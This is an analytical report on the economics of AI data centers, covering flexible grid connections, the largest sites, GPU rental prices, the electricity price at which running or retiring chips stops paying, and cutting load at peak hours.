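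A company can sometimes connect to the grid early by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under stress. *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (Mishra, Omidi and Almassalkhi, 2026) simulated a year of such limits at a 100-megawatt site. In the simulation, slowing the least valuable jobs first lowered the cost of meeting the limits, and on-site generation and storage lowered it further.

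The limits cost much less than a delay. If they apply in 1 percent of hours and the site shuts down completely each time, an H100 loses 88 hours a year, worth about $210 at the full rent of $2.40 an hour. Opening a year sooner is worth about $9,400 per GPU, even counting only the $1.07 an hour left after paying for the chip and building.

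## What operators do: choosing sites, generating on site, switching off

The delay models imply that a company should accept more expensive power to open a site sooner, at least while rents are well above the cost of the chips. The sites companies have built are broadly consistent with this, but few of them test it well, because places with cheap power are often quick to build in too.

### Where the largest sites are

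Epoch AI tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *AI data centers*, it covers 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The table lists the three largest sites now running and the five largest planned ones, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | State | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power |
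|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 MW | |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | | 1,750 MW (2028) |
| Meta Hyperion | Louisiana | | 1,632 MW (2028) |

These are rough estimates. Epoch AI often infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible on its roof, and expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle could therefore have from 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and the order of the top three is uncertain. A large site may also divide its chips among many jobs and users, so the largest site doesn't necessarily host the largest training run.

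The six sites are in six different states. None is in Washington, where customers of Chelan County's public utility paid 3.67 cents per kWh in 2024, and none is in the Gulf or the Nordic countries. Their absence from the cheapest places is only weak evidence that the power price doesn't decide where companies build, because a small utility with cheap power could hardly supply a gigawatt at the same price, and the owners' power contracts are mostly private.

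The executives who order these sites complain about the amount of power they can get, not its price. Works in Progress quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying the company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman have said similar things. All three would benefit from faster permits and grid connections, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. The same article gives a more useful survey figure, which is that 62 percent of data centers are considering off-grid power, either to start sooner or for reliability, even though grid power is cheaper on average.

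### Stargate Abilene: cheap power in a fast-growing grid

Stargate Abilene is the flagship of a venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank. Works in Progress expects it to cost well over $40 billion and to draw 1.2 gigawatts at peak from the Texas grid. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 824 megawatts. At Epoch's default PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would draw about 1.15 gigawatts at peak, so the site appears to be nearly complete.

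Electricity for Abilene's 824 megawatts of IT equipment would cost about $400 million a year at Texas's early-2026 industrial price of 6.90 cents per kWh, using the running example's load factor and PUE. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical purchase cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is IT hardware. Spreading that cost over the equipment's life with the earlier recovery factors gives about $7.4 billion a year for Abilene. Electricity is about 5 percent of the combined annual cost.

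Electricity for the same site would cost about $200 million a year more at Virginia's average industrial price. That equals nine days of rent for its GPUs at $2.31 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by the contract between Microsoft and IREN.

Power is cheap in Texas, but the choice of Abilene is not clear evidence that power prices matter, because a company that cared only about speed might have chosen the same place. Texas adds power plants quickly, partly because its grid operator lets new plants connect before all the line upgrades are finished, provided they turn off when the lines are full. This speed advantage may not last. In October 2025, data centers with a total demand of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the Texas grid, whose record demand is 85.9 gigawatts.

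### Memphis: gas turbines before the grid

xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, is a better test because the fast option there cost more. When the site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. xAI didn't wait for a larger connection. It installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site, planning to keep them only for emergency backup once the grid upgrades were complete.

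Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. At the peak draw estimated earlier for a cluster of that size, the grid connection could have run about 6,000 of them. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* suggests that a one-year H100 contract cost $2.15 to $2.45 an hour at the time, so the other 94,000 chips would have rented for nearly $160 million a month.

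At Modo Energy's figure of 12.5 cents per kWh, on-site gas would have added only about $3 million a month to those chips' power bill compared with the price in the running example. Power from turbines installed in a hurry probably cost more than that. But because xAI had already bought the chips, it would have come out ahead at any power price below about $2.20 per kWh.

A choice like this puts only a lower limit on what an operator would pay for power. xAI must have valued an hour of H100 time at more than the few extra cents it paid for power, but it might have been willing to pay ten times as much. Its decision also doesn't show that the power price was irrelevant when it chose Memphis.

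SpaceX now owns the Memphis sites, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX recently cut its rents for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. That $4.50 cut is more than 20 times the cost of running a GB200 GPU for an hour on gas at 12.5 cents per kWh.

Falling rents also affect whether a site that opens late loses the missed year's sales or only postpones them. If rents keep falling, an hour sold early in 2026 was worth more than one sold later in its place, which favors companies that paid for speed. The evidence on rents is mixed so far. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in November 2026, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports weekly gains for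 the H100, H200 and B200 at the end of that month.

### Horinger: a site short of good chips

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is in a region with abundant coal and wind power. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. It uses Huawei's Ascend chips, and as calculated earlier, Huawei's systems use enough extra electricity to cancel out China's lower power price. Cheap power hasn't been enough to attract the largest sites to a country that can't buy the best chips.

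Chip supply, export rules and security all affect which countries get large sites. A company's decision to stay out of a country with cheap power is therefore weak evidence of how much the power price matters to it.

### Whether cheap power reaches the renter

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells prepaid blocks of GPU time at a price that doesn't vary with the local cost of electricity. It charges $5.97 per H100-hour in every region it lists, including Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

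The possible saving on electricity is small. An H100 uses 1.04 kWh an hour, which costs 10.7 cents at Virginia's average industrial electricity price in early 2026, or 1.8 percent of the rent. Even the large gap in electricity prices between Washington State and California amounts to only 13 cents per H100-hour. Renters can save far more by changing provider, since the H100 prices that IntuitionLabs collected range from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour.

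According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), providers usually hold the hourly price of short-term GPU rentals steady for long periods. They raise it when their machines are full and lower it when too many are idle. Rental prices therefore follow demand for GPUs, and a provider with cheap power keeps the savings as profit.

This evidence covers only one large company's list prices. SemiAnalysis notes that most rentals are privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. A developer that rents 50 megawatts of GPUs for five years may well get a share of the savings from cheap power. The narrow spread of on-demand prices across countries, described earlier, supports the same conclusion as the AWS list but has the same limitation.

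### When to switch off a GPU

A company should run a GPU it already owns whenever an hour of its time is worth more than its marginal running cost. Counting only electricity, the power price at which the two are equal is

break-even price per kWh = value of a GPU-hour ÷ kWh per GPU-hour

For an H100 renting at $2.40 an hour, as in the 2025 figures used earlier, the result is $2.40 ÷ 1.04 kWh = $2.31 per kWh, about 28 times the electricity price in the running example.

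Rents have risen since then. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of completed rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October and the median advertised price at $3.53. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* lists a cheapest offer of 53.4 cents on November 14, up 99 percent in a week.

| Chip and type of price | Rent per hour | Energy per hour | Break-even price per kWh |
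|---|---|---|---|
| B200, late November 2026 | $9.52 | 1.7 kWh | $5.60 |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | 1.04 kWh | $3.39 |
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | 1.04 kWh | $2.63 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 1.04 kWh | $2.26 |
| A100, cheapest offer | $0.53 | 0.66 kWh | $0.81 |
| A100, cheapest offer a week earlier | $0.27 | 0.66 kWh | $0.40 |

The B200 row assumes the same energy use as a GB200 GPU. The A100 figure assumes that an eight-GPU server rated at 6.5 kW draws the same share of its rating as the H100 server did during training.

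Wholesale power almost never costs this much. The highest daily price for peak hours in PJM in August 2026 was 15 cents per kWh, but single hours can cost far more. Works in Progress gives the example of a 4 kWh clothes dryer load, which can cost anywhere from minus 12 cents to $20 at wholesale prices. At the top of that range, $5 per kWh, an hour of H100 time costs $5.20 in electricity. An owner who pays wholesale prices should switch off H100s in such an hour and keep B200s running.

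Idling an H100 instead of turning off its server saves less power, which raises the break-even price at a $2.40 rent from $2.31 to $3.10. An owner with a fixed-price power contract saves only the contract price by switching off, unless the contract allows resale of unused power, in which case the wholesale price applies. An owner who has already rented the chip to someone else usually can't switch it off.

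Rent may also be the wrong measure of an hour's value. A company that uses its GPUs to answer queries earns money from tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. A developer with spare GPUs can still compare the value of its own use with the rent, and some now do. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who see startups quietly offering capacity they had reserved.

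### When electricity decides that a chip retires

An A100's electricity costs about 5.5 cents an hour at 8.34 cents per kWh. If repairs, staff and other costs that stop when the chip is retired add 5 cents, and customers rent it 90 percent of the time, the owner needs to charge about 12 cents an hour to justify keeping it running. The lowest rental price offered in mid-November was more than four times that.

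In Britain, where power costs 21 to 35 cents per kWh, the same chip must rent for 21 to 31 cents an hour to be worth running. The cheapest A100 offer in early November was about 27 cents, so an owner renting at that price and paying the highest British power prices would have lost money every hour. Electricity costs are therefore a reason to retire only the chips with the lowest rents, and first in places where power is expensive.

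At American prices, A100 rents are still well above the 12-cent limit. If they fell by 28 percent a year, the hardware depreciation rate in the earlier formula, they would take four and a half years to drop from 53 cents to that limit, by which time the A100 would be almost 11 years old.

However, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the short-term price of renting an A100 rose 20 percent between March and September 2026, and the share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74 to 90 percent. Ornn estimates that the rate on a five-year contract is 80 percent of the one-month rate for an A100 and 60 percent for an H100. Ornn sells price data, and its long-term prices are analysts' estimates, not binding offers.

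A signed contract is stronger evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. But one contract doesn't establish the price of other A100s, and older chips have done worse. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) finds that the median advertised price for the oldest group of GPUs fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026. The true fall is probably larger, because chips that nobody wants to rent eventually disappear from such lists.

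A company that uses chips for its own work chooses instead between running old chips and buying new ones. It saves money by replacing the old chips when a new one's full cost is less than the running cost of the old chips needed for the same work. If an A100 costs 10.5 cents an hour to run and a GB200 GPU costs $2.03 an hour in total, replacement saves money only if the GB200 does the work of more than 19 A100s. At British power prices, that number falls to between 9 and 12. Expensive electricity shortens a chip's useful life in this case because old chips use more electricity for each calculation.

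Some work suits old chips unusually well. In Ornn's figures, generating text with the open model gpt-oss-120b costs less than half as much per token on a rented A100 as on a rented H100. The exact ratio is unreliable because the comparison combines measurements from different setups.

At a site that can't get more power, the owner also has to consider whether a new chip would earn more per kWh than the old one. An A100 renting for 53 cents an hour brings in 81 cents per kWh. The server and network for a new GB200 GPU cost about $1.48 an hour. After that cost, renting out the GB200 at the IREN contract's $2.31 an hour leaves 49 cents per kWh, so the owner should keep the A100. At the B200's November rent of $9.52 an hour, the GB200 would leave $4.73 per kWh, so the owner should replace the A100 even though it still earns far more than its electricity costs.

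The building may prevent an operator from replacing old GPUs with new ones, because an older air-cooled hall can't cool or power an NVL72 rack without major work. Tom's Hardware cites power constraints and legacy infrastructure as reasons old GPUs remain profitable. Scarce power slows the arrival of new chips, which supports rental prices for all the chips already running. An old building also limits what else its owner could do with the space.

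Past retirements don't suggest that electricity was the main reason for switching chips off. Zeoli notes that NVIDIA dropped support for the V100's generation from CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its chips, in August 2025, eight years after launch, and that Microsoft retired the V100s in its cloud the following month. An owner can keep such a chip running on old software, but fewer customers will want it.

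### Cutting load at peak times

In PJM, a cluster can lower its capacity charge by switching off during the grid's busiest hours, which can be worthwhile even if hourly energy prices almost never justify switching off. At the 2028/29 price of about $306 per megawatt of load per day, each kW drawn in those hours costs $112 a year. If five hours determine the charge, avoiding them saves $22 per kWh, more than eight times the break-even price for an H100 renting at $2.74 an hour.

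The owner doesn't know in advance which hours will count toward the charge. Switching off H100s to avoid it saves money if the owner can cover all of those hours with at most about 42 hours of downtime a year. For B200s at their November rent, the limit is about 20 hours.

Faster grid connection could be worth much more. Works in Progress cites a study that found most of the United States could add 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers disconnected for 22 hours a year, a few hours at a time. A site can cover those hours by switching off its chips, running the backup generators that most data centers already have, or installing batteries. The table shows the approximate yearly cost per GPU of each option, based on peak power draw, October and November rents, a battery price of $1,300 per kW and the average running cost of American oil-fired plants.

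| How the site covers 22 hours | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing backup generators (fuel only) | $10 | $23 |
| Switching off the chips | $60 | $209 |
| New four-hour batteries | $221 | $495 |

Generators are the cheapest option where air-quality permits allow them. For either chip, switching off costs less than buying batteries, although an interrupted customer might demand compensation. All three options cost very little compared with the value of opening a year sooner, which the earlier calculation put at roughly $9,400 per H100.

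With gains that large, data centers should be competing to offer flexibility. The main obstacle seems to be that utilities can't yet rely on it. CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, by Arushi Sharma Frank, explains that grid planners assume every large customer will draw full power at the same time. They won't count on a promise to cut load that they can't verify, and operators lack the data to prove how their sites will behave. Frank proposes that utilities offer faster or larger connections to customers who accept binding cuts at peak hours, with controls and live measurements that the grid operator can check.

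The Electric Power Research Institute is working with Google, Oracle, NVIDIA, several utilities and the software company Emerald AI to test ways of delaying computing work during grid stress, backed by batteries. Separately, the data center company Verrus and a national laboratory demonstrated fast load cuts and disconnection from the grid on a 70-megawatt test bed. They used equipment other than the GPUs, so the chips didn't have to slow down.

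Frank, who advises Emerald AI, doesn't say how much load either project cut or for how long, and doesn't identify a site that got its connection sooner as a result. The trials support the claim that data centers can draw less power from the grid when asked. Whether a utility will connect a gigawatt site years earlier because it can do this depends on contracts that Frank is still urging utilities to write.
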